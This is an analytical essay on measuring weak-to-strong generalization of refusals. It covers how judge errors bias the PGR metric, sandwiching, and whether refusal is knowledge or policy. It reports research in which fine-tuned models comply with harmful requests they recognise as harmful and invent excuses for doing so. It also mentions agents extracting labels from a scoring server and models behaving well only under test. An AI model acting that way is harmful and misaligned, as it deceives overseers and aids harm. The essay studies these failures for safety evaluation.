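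The Rogan–Gladen correction can be used even when the human-labelled responses aren't a representative sample. For example, an experimenter might already have a labelled set, built to study judge errors, in which half the responses are harmful. PPI would give a biased estimate from such a set, as Lee and colleagues show, but Rogan–Gladen would not as long as *t* and *f* are the same there as in the experiment. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this advantage in a test against its own calibration method, whose estimates were off by up to 14 points when the share of good responses changed. But *t* and *f* may differ from one model to another, so reusing old labels is risky for PGR. For a new experiment, it seems better to draw a fresh random sample from each model and use PPI++. About half of the labels should go to the student, whose score has the most influence on the sampling error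 when PGR is near 0.5.

Even PPI++ needs a reasonable number of labels. In Fiedler's biology case, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.2 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 19.5 that excludes the true lead of 4.8. With such a poor judge, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labelled questions, and the two models probably happened to differ more on those.

All these corrections also treat the human labels as correct. If lay raters miss technical harm more often in the student's responses than in the supervisor's, that difference will bias the corrected PGR. Collecting more labels from the same raters would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

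### How much labelling a judge can save

The hope behind these methods is that a judge will let a few human labels do the work of many. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove a limit on this. Their argument has two steps:

1. The possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the true ones. No unbiased method can make *n* human labels worth more than *n*/(1 − ρ²), however many responses the judge reads. PPI++ comes as close to this as any method can.
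2. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test gets a good score, ρ² is at most 0.5. The human labels are then worth at most twice their number.

If a model responds safely to 95% of harmful prompts, a judge that labels every response safe agrees with the true labels 95% of the time but provides no information. A judge's agreement rate on these responses therefore means little unless it exceeds 95%.

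The proof assumes that the judge and human raters give yes-or-no labels, that the experimenter randomly picks which responses humans label, and that the method is unbiased and uses no other information about the prompts. A similar limit holds for PPI++ when the judge gives probabilities. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-bench, savings from yes-or-no judging stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

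For refusals, the condition compares how often the judge labels a response correctly with how often the model responds safely. A judge could be more capable than the ceiling and still be subject to the limit, because a well-trained ceiling may be safe 98% of the time. In the running example, the judge agrees with the true labels on 89% of the ceiling's responses, just below the ceiling's safe-response rate of 90%, so the limit applies. With the judge's help, 100 human labels on those responses are worth about 145. The limit doesn't apply to the supervisor or the student, but 100 labels are still worth only about 200 and 123 respectively. The judge saves the fewest labels on the student, the model it misjudges most often.

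The saving can exceed this limit when judging is much easier than responding well. If the judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model under test, the maximum saving rises from twofold to tenfold. This is another reason to give the judge the policy and a note on each prompt. But if the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model, human labelling remains the main cost of a trustworthy PGR.

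### What to report

Lee and colleagues and Fiedler both want papers to stop presenting raw judge scores as measurements of the model. Lee and colleagues ask for a corrected score with an interval that accounts for the limited numbers of test responses and human labels. Fiedler's checklist adds the judge's error rates for each model, *J* with an interval, the difference in *J* between models, and whether the models shared a calibration set. If *J* is low or differs between models, the paper should weaken its claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the best result. A shared correction can mislead even when the difference in *J* is not statistically significant. Fiedler found this on mathematics questions, where a shared correction produced a confident difference between two models that were practically tied.

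*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) follows much of this advice. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper, and reported the judge's accuracy on matching pairs (87.1%) and non-matching pairs (96.8%). It also printed the raw and corrected percentages side by side, so readers can see that the correction did not change the main conclusions.

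A PGR needs these figures for all three models, and an interval of its own. The experimenter can get one by *bootstrapping*, which means repeating the calculation on random redraws of the data:

1. Draw prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and keep the three models' responses to each prompt together.
2. Redraw the human-labelled prompts separately in the same way, and use them to correct each model's rate.
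3. Compute the gap between ceiling and supervisor, and then PGR.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values for each.

If the interval for the gap includes zero, the paper should give the three corrected rates and leave PGR out.

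## How much the choice of judge changes measured refusal

The direct way to measure how much the judge matters is to collect responses to the same prompts from one weak supervisor, student and ceiling, then compute PGR once for each judge. Two experiments come close, but neither yields a PGR, so their evidence is indirect. Lyu and colleagues had three judges but no ceiling. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, had a ceiling and two kinds of judge, but they give no score for the weak supervisor's own responses.

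### Above the ceiling or level with it

Tao and Li split about 100,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF into two parts. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on the human labels in one part and had it label the other. They then used DPO to train a larger model on OPT-125M's labels. The ceiling was the same larger model trained on the human labels for the same pairs. OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs.

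The main judge was a reward model built on Mistral-7B. Tao and Li call its score "gold reward", although it is a model's output, not a gold label. The table gives average scores for two of the students, including scores with two other small supervisors.

| Source of the training labels | Score of OPT-1.3B | Score of Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (ceiling) | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
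| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

The student outscored its ceiling in five of the six cases. If the ceiling also outscored the supervisor, as one would expect, PGR was above 1 in those five. The exact value depends on the supervisor's score, which is missing. For OPT-1.3B trained on OPT-125M's labels, PGR would be 1.08 if the supervisor's own responses scored 2.0, and 1.33 if they scored 4.0.

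For each of five students, GPT-4 compared the student's responses with the ceiling's on 100 random test prompts. Each student won close to 50% of the comparisons, which makes PGR about 1, lower than the reward model's estimate. But 100 prompts leave a margin of error of about ten points either way. If the supervisor would win 30% of comparisons with the ceiling, student win rates of 40% and 60% correspond to PGRs of 0.5 and 1.5. The GPT-4 result is therefore compatible with full recovery, with the reward model's higher estimate, and with recovery of only half the gap.

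The two judges may disagree less than the headline suggests. Under the logistic function, the OPT-1.3B student's lead of 0.21 predicts a win rate of 55%, which can't be distinguished from a tie with 100 prompts. The Mistral-7B student's lead of 0.71 predicts 67%, which does look inconsistent with a tie. However, these predictions assume the same lead on every prompt, and they move towards 50% if the lead varies a lot.

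The reward model's own scores also give only weak support for the smaller lead. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five random splits of the data, the student averaged 4.81 and the ceiling 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. If the runs are independent, the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.23, so I would call it a tie. Two other reward models also scored students trained on weak feedback higher, which is some support for the lead, but all three judges are reward models and may share the same biases.

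### What gold reward was rewarding

One of Tao and Li's follow-up experiments shows how far gold reward can diverge from human labels. They trained OPT-1.3B on OPT-125M's labels, using only the pairs where those labels contradicted the human annotators. The model's gold reward still rose by 1.79 over its untrained score, which is 74% of the 2.41 gain from training on human labels.

Tao and Li attribute this to the supervisor erring mostly when the two replies are about equally good. On the pairs where the supervisor disagreed with the human annotators, the reward model agreed with the supervisor 44.3% of the time and GPT-4 did 46% of the time. Random mistakes were far more damaging. A model trained only on randomly chosen pairs with the human labels reversed had a final gold reward of 1.53, below its score before training.

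Tao and Li argue from this that accuracy on human preference pairs is a questionable measure. They present their results as a challenge to Burns and colleagues, whose students recovered only about 10% of the gap by that measure. The two studies used different models and data, so we can't be sure that the choice of measure explains the whole contrast. A PGR above 1 may also reflect a weak ceiling. The HH-RLHF labels are noisy, as Bai and colleagues' poor agreement with the crowdworkers suggests, and a ceiling trained on them may be fairly easy to beat.

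GPT-4 also had trouble with the close pairs. Tao and Li asked it for its preference ten times on each of 100 pairs and recorded how often it gave its more common answer. The average was 0.84 on pairs where the supervisor and the annotators agreed, and 0.66 where they didn't. With ten tosses of a fair coin, the more common side would come up 0.62 of the time on average. When a student is close to its ceiling, many of the comparisons that determine PGR may be close pairs like these, and a judge's answer on any one of them is very weak evidence of which response is better.

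Neither judge scores refusals separately. GPT-4 was instructed to give a single score covering harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, and a good refusal may contain little detail. If the 100 prompts had the same mix as the published dataset, only about 27 of them came from its harmlessness part, and the margin of error on those alone would be about 19 points.

Some disagreement between a score and a win rate is normal even with a single judge. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score responses individually and compare them in pairs. The two verdicts conflicted in 23.32% of cases, counting those where one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Their method reduced this to 14.89%. It replaces the single whole-number score with an average over a finer scale, weighted by the judge's probability for each score, and changes how the judge settles close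 comparisons. The questions came from general chat benchmarks, so the rate for refusals could be higher or lower. Comparisons between judges should still use the same format for all of them, or the effect of the format will look like an effect of the judge.

### Phrase lists and model judges

The refusal judge that takes the least compute is a phrase list, which counts a response as a refusal if it contains wording such as "I cannot". A refusal detector and a model judge often disagreed in *Enmo Safety*, but the two methods can also agree almost perfectly. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used both methods on responses to 805 harmless instructions from models they had altered internally to refuse nearly everything.

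| Altered model | Refusals by phrase list | Refusals by model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.27% | 98.39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.91% | 96.52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.88% | 100.00% |

The largest difference is 2.1 points, or 17 responses. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to paraphrased refusals that the list misses. The shortfall occurs mainly with the two Qwen models, so even here the error depends somewhat on which model wrote the response. In a weak-to-strong experiment with a ten-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, undercounting the student's refusals by 2.1 points would lower PGR by 0.21.

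However, this was an easy test because nearly every response was a refusal, which left few answers for a phrase list to misclassify. The list in *SafeSteer* includes "illegal", "unethical" and "I'm sorry", and a match anywhere in the response counts as a refusal. A response that began with "I'm sorry you're dealing with acne" and then gave good advice would be counted as a refusal.

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same weakness on a harmful request. A user asks a reasoning model for a sexist email about a colleague. The model writes that this would be "unethical and illegal" and that it does not condone such behaviour, then writes the email anyway. A phrase list applied to the whole text, including the reasoning, would count this as a refusal. Reasoning models often discuss a request before answering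 it, so an experiment with a reasoning student and a non-reasoning supervisor could easily credit the student with refusals it did not make.

Li and colleagues used the altered models only as a step in training a normal model to refuse harmful requests. They used only the phrase list to check whether the trained models refused too many harmless requests. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 2.24% to 3.98%, or from 18 responses to 32. Misreading a dozen responses could erase most of that increase or nearly double it, so measuring over-refusal at such low rates requires a more careful judge than measuring the 96% rates did.

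### Safety classifiers

On six benchmarks of harmful prompts, Li and colleagues judged responses with Llama-Guard-4-12B, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. On a seventh, SORRY-Bench, they used the benchmark's own trained scoring model. When Llama-3.2-3B had a standing instruction never to produce unsafe content, Llama Guard flagged no responses as harmful on its six benchmarks, while SORRY-Bench's scorer counted 17.05% of responses as failures. The average over all seven, 2.44%, comes entirely from SORRY-Bench.

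The measured benefit of training also differs between the six Llama Guard benchmarks and SORRY-Bench. Li and colleagues' training cut Llama-3.2-3B's average failure rate on the Llama Guard benchmarks by 45%, from 2.9% to 1.6%, but cut its failure rate on SORRY-Bench by only 4%, from 19.55% to 18.86%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reductions were much closer, at 69% and 62%.

The prompts changed along with the judge, so either could explain the Llama result. SORRY-Bench may contain harder or more debatable requests, or its scorer may apply a stricter policy. Running both classifiers on all seven sets of responses would separate these explanations with little effort. Until someone does this, the *SafeSteer* figures show that an average over benchmarks can depend almost entirely on one judge, but they don't show that the judge was wrong.

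### How much a check against human labels establishes

In and colleagues checked their judge against human labels. The judge combined votes from three models, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on whether a response complied with a harmful request. It found 92% of the responses that people labeled compliant (recall), and people agreed with 88% of the responses it flagged as compliant (precision).

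These are good figures, and many papers report nothing comparable. But they don't show whether the errors were the same for each model, which matters most for PGR.

A judge's overall recall and precision can conceal differences in its accuracy between models, and these differences can distort the measured PGR. In the earlier example, the true safe-response rates are 60%, 75% and 90%, and the true PGR is 0.50. Suppose a judge catches 98% of harmful responses from the supervisor and the ceiling but only 80% from the student, and wrongly flags 4.2% of safe responses from every model. With equal numbers of responses from each model, its overall recall is 0.92 and its precision 0.88, the same values In and colleagues report, but the measured PGR is 0.66.

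Precision also doesn't transfer easily between models, because it depends on the share of responses that are harmful. If half the responses in the human check were harmful, a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.88 imply that the judge wrongly flags about 12.5% of safe responses. The same judge would have a precision of only about 45% on a ceiling model that responds harmfully 10% of the time.

The choice of voters matters too. The models that In and colleagues tested were built on Qwen and Llama, the same families as two of the three voters. Those two voters had 7 and 8 billion parameters, while some of the tested models had 14 or 32 billion. Together, the two could outvote GPT-4.1-mini, the third voter. A majority vote corrects a mistake that one voter makes alone but not one that two voters share, and models from the families under test might well share some. The overall agreement with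 people is reassuring, but a breakdown by model would show whether the vote was equally reliable on the largest ones.

### Judging stronger models and similar models

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a judge grades responses from models of quite different ability. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when judges trained on weak models' responses grade stronger models. Its main dataset consists of competition mathematics problems with known answers. The weak models solved between 17% and 26% of the problems on a single attempt, and the strong models between 42% and 50%.

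Singh and colleagues trained judges from three base models, with three training methods for each. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model to the same problem, and the judge had to pick the correct one. Because both answers came from the same model, the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. The weak and strong test sets used the same problems, so the strong set wasn't harder simply because its problems were harder.

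All nine judges trained on weak answers were less accurate on strong ones. Retraining on strong answers raised that accuracy in every case, by as much as 7.6 percentage points for a judge built on Mistral-24B. On weak answers, the retrained judges were nearly as accurate as the original judges, and sometimes more accurate. Singh and colleagues report similar patterns on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields including law and philosophy. Neither dataset measures safety, and detecting a subtle error in a proof is different from detecting a harmful detail in a polite reply. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a safety classifier trained on older models' responses will be equally accurate on a new student's.

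A judge that is less accurate on the student and ceiling than on the supervisor can raise or lower measured PGR, depending on which mistakes it makes. In the running example, suppose the judge misclassifies 10% of the supervisor's safe responses and 10% of its harmful ones. If both error rates rise to 18% for the student and the ceiling, PGR falls from 0.50 to 0.45. If the judge instead misses 25% of their harmful responses but still misclassifies only 10% of their safe ones, PGR rises to 0.62.

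Judges also did worse on questions absent from their training, even when the answers came from the same models as before. If a human check of a refusal judge uses prompts the judge was trained on, the measured error rates will probably be lower than the judge's error rates in the experiment.

Measured refusal may also depend on how similar the judge is to the model it judges. Singh and colleagues excluded each judge's base model from the models that wrote its training answers, because earlier studies had found that models can recognise their own responses and tend to favour them. In a weak-to-strong experiment the student and the ceiling share a base model, so a judge from that family may favour both. If it scored both five points too high, PGR in the running example would rise from 0.50 to 0.57. The same error would raise any PGR below 1, because it widens the student's lead over the supervisor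 without changing its distance from the ceiling.

In Tao and Li's Mistral-7B result, the reward model was also built on Mistral-7B. This family resemblance can't easily explain why the student beat the ceiling, because both were Mistral models. But it could have raised both scores relative to those of an OPT supervisor, which would have affected a PGR computed from them.

### Testing several judges on one set of responses

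One experiment could measure most of these effects together. It needs a single weak supervisor, student and ceiling, a written policy, and prompts that none of the judges has trained on. The models would each answer perhaps 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, and the responses would then stay fixed. The experimenter would proceed as follows:

1. Run a phrase list, a safety classifier and a range of language models over every response. The language models should range from weaker than the student to much stronger. At each level, one should come from the student's family and one from another, so that the effect of strength can be separated from that of similarity.
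2. Give all the language models the same instructions and the same format, with one response at a time and a yes-or-no verdict.
3. Have experts label a random sample of responses from each model without knowing which model wrote them. Specialists should read the technical ones.
4. For each judge, report the two error rates on each of the three models, the resulting PGR, and its difference from the PGR based on expert labels.

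The number of expert labels determines how small a bias the experiment can detect. If experts label 300 responses to harmful prompts from each model, then at the safe-response rates in the running example they would find about 120 harmful responses from the supervisor, 75 from the student and 30 from the ceiling. If a judge misses about a fifth of these, the difference between its miss rates on the student and the supervisor has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A difference that large would shift PGR by about 0.14. So 900 labels would be enough to detect a bias that makes a mediocre result look good, but not to establish PGR to two decimal places.

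Experts would use their time better if they labelled every response on which the judges disagreed and only a random sample of the rest. Each label from that sample would then need more weight, to represent the responses nobody read. The sample shouldn't be too small, because only it can reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

To help explain any uneven errors, editors could remove the opening disclaimers from some of the harmful responses, leave the harmful content unchanged, and have the judges grade the edited versions. Suppose a judge had missed more harmful responses from the student than from the supervisor. If the difference disappeared after editing, the student's wording caused it. If the difference remained, the more likely causes would be the content itself or some less obvious resemblance between the judge and the student.

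The most useful result would be how PGR changes with the strength of the judge. If judges weaker than the student came close to the experts' PGR, the lack of a stronger grader would matter less for this kind of prompt than it seems to. If their PGR moved steadily away from the experts' as the student's lead over them grew, experimenters could estimate the size and direction of the error to expect from a weaker judge. If even the strongest judge disagreed with the experts, I would reread the policy before concluding that the judge is wrong, since the judge and the experts may have interpreted it differently.

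## Whether the experiment still says anything about generative safety

Suppose all the judges in such a comparison agreed with the experts, so that nobody doubted the measured PGR. A critic could still argue that this PGR is no evidence about supervising a model more capable than any available judge.

### How strong the judge has to be

A judge can't catch what it doesn't understand, so the critic thinks it must be at least as capable as the student. The usual reply is that checking work takes less skill than producing it. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the special task features that methods for helping human supervisors tend to exploit. "Special" is a fair description, because only some tasks have this feature.

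A weak judge is good enough to grade a plain refusal such as "I can't help with that". The hard part is deciding whether the request calls for a refusal, and a judge with a note saying that the prompt is harmful doesn't have to decide that. The judge's job also gets no harder as the student improves, because a student that knows a great deal of chemistry can decline in the same words as one that knows none. None of this depends on checking being easier than writing, since a plain refusal is as easy to write as it is to recognise.

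Technical help is different. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that probably makes moves top players couldn't reliably recognise as good. People can still test its play by seeing who wins, but the equivalent test for a poison recipe would be to make the poison and use it.

Harmful help may even be harder to check than to write. The writer needs to know only one way of getting the result, but before passing a response as safe, a judge has to be sure that nothing in it completes any of the possible ways. A student far enough ahead of the judge in skill will also get past it, even if the judge can check work by somewhat more skilled writers. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues' judges were less accurate on strong models' mathematics than on weak models'. But that result doesn't show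 how large a skill gap a judge can handle in dangerous chemistry.

A judge weaker than a model can also sometimes use that model to reach better verdicts than either would reach alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. Some questions came from MMLU, and others were about a 5,000-word story, for which participants had five minutes. People with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

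The evidence is thin, with four people and 100 questions per task. On each task, Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person who had outscored the model without help and so couldn't stand in for a weak supervisor. They also didn't test an assistant trained to mislead people. Still, a lay judge could ask a model from outside the student's family what each step in a chemistry answer is for.

The judge therefore needs to match the student only on the prompt's subject, and only when the score depends on whether a response would really help someone do harm.

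### Borrowing a judge that future supervisors won't have

For technical prompts, the experiment usually needs a judge that knows more than the weak supervisor. A critic can object that nobody will have such a judge for a superhuman model, so the experiment simulates a situation that will never arise.

The best answer to this is *sandwiching*, Cotra's name for an experiment that places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. For example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give good medical advice, and clinicians then check the advice. The first group is in the position everyone will be in with future models. The clinicians' only role is to show the researchers whether the first group succeeded.

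As Burns and colleagues point out, a weak-to-strong experiment resembles this arrangement, with the weak supervisor in place of the less capable people. The strong ceiling also has a counterpart, because in Bowman and colleagues' description the experts compare the finished model with one trained under their own careful supervision. On this view, researchers should use a strong judge for measurement while they still have one.

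The defence holds only if the less capable group uses no help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written, and the experts take part only at the end of each cycle. In the comments on her post, Cotra endorsed a reader's statement that the experts should be "completely and totally absent from the training process". In a refusal experiment, the judge must not supply labels or rewards to the student, filter the weak supervisor's responses, or influence two less obvious decisions.

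The experimenter has to decide when to stop training. Researchers save copies of a model as it trains, called *checkpoints*, and picking the copy that the judge scores highest uses information that the weak supervisor doesn't have. Burns and colleagues found that, on their language tasks, choosing the stopping point with gold labels added about 15 percentage points to PGR compared with training to the end, and about 10 compared with choosing it with weak labels. This could raise a PGR from 0.50 to 0.65 without the student learning anything more from its supervisor. The experimenter can avoid this by fixing the number of training steps in advance, or by stopping when the student agrees most with the weak supervisor on prompts outside the training set.

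The other decision is which training method to use, and here the condition is harder to meet because sandwiching involves repetition. Bowman and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, the less capable group adjusts the model until they are satisfied with it. The experts then give their verdict, and in the outer loop the researchers revise the technique and start again. After a few rounds, the technique owes something to the experts, even if they never labelled a training example. (Wen and colleagues' agents took this much further when they extracted labels from a scoring server.)

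Using a second judge for the final result doesn't solve this problem, because two accurate judges reveal the same information. Bowman and colleagues want a technique that works on the first attempt, without feedback from the outer loop. The most important PGR is therefore the one measured on a new task and a new student, with every setting fixed before the judge reads anything.

Even a well-run sandwiching experiment uses models that experts can check, so its results may not carry over to models that nobody can check. Cotra assumes that techniques that let less capable people match more capable ones have a good chance of continuing to work. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, so a student might learn to imitate its human supervisors. Today's large models are surprisingly bad at imitating the errors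 of small ones, which may make current results look too good.

To see how much this could matter, they made imitation trivial by adding the weak supervisor's answer to every prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the added confidence term.

A supervisor's mistakes about refusals might be just as easy to imitate if they follow a simple rule, such as refusing every request that contains the word "kill". Random mistakes follow no rule that the student could learn, so a high PGR with a supervisor that errs at random would be little evidence of a high PGR with one that errs systematically. Experimenters should therefore report how often the student repeats its supervisor's mistakes.

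Sandwiching also doesn't show whether a model behaves well only while someone is testing it. Cotra accepts that her proposed projects aren't designed to find this kind of deception, though she hopes they would reveal milder forms of it early.

### Refusal as knowledge and refusal as policy

Weak-to-strong training seems promising because the weak supervisor may only have to bring out what the strong model already knows, rather than teach it. Burns and colleagues hope this is the case, and they say the strong ceiling should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows". This makes sense for a science question, but it is less clear for a refusal, because facts about locks don't determine whether a model should explain how to pick them.

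A reader's comment on Cotra's post gives the example of a lawyer drafting a contract, who knows the law better than the client but doesn't know what the client wants. A strong student is in the lawyer's position. It may know much better than its supervisor which chemicals are dangerous, but it can't learn from chemistry how cautious its developer wants it to be.

If refusal is mainly a matter of knowledge, the gold responses only get the strong model to act on what it already understands about harm. The ceiling then shows how much it understands, and PGR is the share that weak supervision brought out. If refusal is mainly a matter of policy, the ceiling shows how well the strong model follows one developer's rules after seeing good examples, and another developer's gold responses would give the same model a different ceiling. PGR then measures how much of those rules the student learned from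 a supervisor that applied them badly.

Ordinary training can also separate recognising harm from refusing, which Orgad and colleagues did by deleting weights. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied reasoning models that had received further training on subjects such as mathematics and code. Before this training, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT. Afterwards, they gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 95%. Yet when asked whether the same prompts were safe or unsafe, the trained models answered "unsafe" 95–99% of the time.

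A model that called everything unsafe would score 100% on that test, since all the prompts were harmful. But the models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In more than 85% of the cases where a model's reasoning led it to help, that reasoning had correctly noted that the request was harmful or illegal.

Yong and Bach restored refusal in one model by including 50 examples of safe reasoning in its training data. The model then refused more than 95% of the prompts on safety benchmarks. Fifty examples can't cover every kind of harmful request, so the model must have relied on what it already knew. For clear cases, refusal seems to depend mostly on such knowledge, plus a little training to act on it.

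However, Yong and Bach deliberately used unambiguous requests, and policy matters most for disputed ones. Another reader of Cotra's post observed that people mostly agree on the standards for judging medical advice, and expected that deciding what counts as good behaviour more generally would be harder.

Suppose a weak supervisor refuses 70 of 100 questions about picking locks, and a student trained on its responses refuses only 20. If the gold policy is to refuse such questions and the ceiling refuses 95, PGR is −2.0. If the gold policy is to answer them and a ceiling trained on that policy answers 95, PGR is 0.77. The student's responses alone don't show whether it has disobeyed its supervisor or corrected the supervisor's excessive caution.

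Burns and colleagues want a student to be able to disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, and their confidence term encourages this. When the task is to follow a policy, "wrong" has to mean misapplying the rules the supervisor was supposed to follow. If the experimenter trains the weak supervisor on gold responses that follow the same policy as the final test, the supervisor's departures from that policy are mistakes, and a student that corrects them is generalizing. If the student departs from the policy where the supervisor applied it properly, it is disobeying, or has at least failed to learn the rule.

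An off-the-shelf chat model is a poor choice of supervisor for this purpose because it already has a refusal policy. If the test uses a different policy, a high PGR may only mean that the student did not imitate its supervisor.

People overseeing a superhuman model won't have gold labels to tell them which kind of disagreement they face. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the question of how an overseer should respond when a model trained with such methods appears to misbehave. The overseer might do well to defer to a model that answers a question because it knows a chemical is harmless, but should not defer to one that answers because it accepts more risk than the overseer does.

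Asking the model for its reasons may not answer the question. One of Yong and Bach's models justified helping with a plan to steal customers' credit card details by assuming that the user was a security professional, although nothing in the request suggested this.

### Refusals that the student already had

A student that follows the right policy may not have learned it from the weak supervisor. A chat model has usually had safety training already, and the confidence term may strengthen whatever policy it learned then. Starting from a base model only partly avoids this problem. Burns and colleagues warn of "pretraining leakage", where the pretraining text already contains examples of people doing the task well. For recent models, that text may well include refusals by earlier chatbots.

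*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with no chat training, often refused harmful requests outright. The model gave fully harmful answers to only 20.0% of the prompts in HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests.

Ren and colleagues then trained the model on 20,480 mathematics problems. In one version of the data, each solution followed a long reasoning trace in which another model had explored and checked different approaches. The other version had the same problems and solutions but no traces. Neither version was about safety.

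| Version of Qwen3-14B-Base | Fully harmful answers | Responses containing self-rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Trained on mathematics without traces | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Trained on mathematics with traces | 53.7% | 67.3% |

Self-rationalization means the model gives its own excuse for helping, such as "for educational purposes". Two other base models also became much less safe after training with traces, but the drop in safety was much smaller without them.

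On a benchmark of roughly 300 prompts, the rise of 3.3 points without traces could easily be chance, but the rise of 33.7 points with traces could not. Ren and colleagues suggest that long reasoning teaches a model to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusal policy. This is plausible, but the traces also make each example much longer, so the amount of training text may explain part of the difference. Excuses alone don't seem to be enough to cause the larger rise, because training without traces made them five times as common but barely increased harmful answers.

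The judge was GPT-4.1, and an answer counted as harmful only if it received the top score of 5. An answer with some harmful detail could therefore count as safe. Yong and Bach used a threshold of 2 on a five-point scale, so their percentages aren't comparable with these.

Many weak-to-strong experiments could run into the same effect. If the weak supervisor writes long reasoning before each response, that format may make the student's refusals less reliable, regardless of the responses' safety content. PGR wouldn't show this, or how the student behaved before training.

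In an invented experiment, the safe-response rates are 60% for the weak supervisor, 80% for the student and 95% for the ceiling. The untouched student also scores 80%, and a copy of it trained on mathematics with long reasoning scores 46%, much as in Ren and colleagues' results. The recovered share then depends on which model serves as the baseline in the PGR formula:

| Baseline | Safe-response rate | Recovered share |
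|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (the usual PGR) | 60% | 0.57 |
| Untouched student | 80% | 0 |
| Student trained on matched data without safety content | 46% | 0.69 |

The untouched student would also have had a PGR of 0.57, so weak supervision produced no net gain. But the copy trained on matched data shows that the safety content offset a 34-point drop that the rest of the training would have caused. An experimenter needs both controls to tell whether the training had no effect or its safety content made up for a loss.

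The untouched student takes little extra work. It should answer the same prompts with the same instructions, and the same judge should read its responses. The matched control takes more care:

1. The weak supervisor writes the same number of responses as in the main experiment, with similar length and format, but to harmless prompts on unrelated subjects.
2. Someone removes any stray refusals and safety warnings. Yong and Bach's result with 50 examples suggests that even a small number could spoil the control.
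3. A fresh copy of the student trains on these responses for the same number of steps, with the same rule for choosing a checkpoint.
4. The experimenter tests this copy on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, since the training could change over-refusal too.

Every prompt in this control gets an answer, so it may teach the student to comply, which would make the safety content in the main experiment look more effective than it was. A second control could keep the harmful and harmless prompts and the same number of refusals, but assign the refusals to prompts at random. If the student from the main experiment does better on both kinds of prompt than a student trained on this second control, it has learned something about when to refuse, not just to refuse more often.

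The ceiling's training data should also match the student's in format. If people write short gold responses and the weak supervisor writes long reasoning, the format will lower only the student's score. In the invented experiment, a loss of ten points would lower PGR by 0.29, and the experimenter would wrongly blame the drop on poor weak supervision.

A more drastic way to rule out the influence of earlier training is to invent a policy that no model has seen. Burns and colleagues did something similar with images, using DINO students that had seen no classification labels during pretraining. For refusals, the rule might be to decline all questions about bridges built before 1900. The weak supervisor would learn the rule imperfectly, and the experimenter would test whether the student applied it better. Earlier safety training couldn't explain the result, but the student also couldn't draw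 on its knowledge of harm. The experiment would therefore measure how well a weak model can transfer a policy to a strong one, and would reveal little about whether weak supervision can bring out a model's knowledge of poisons.
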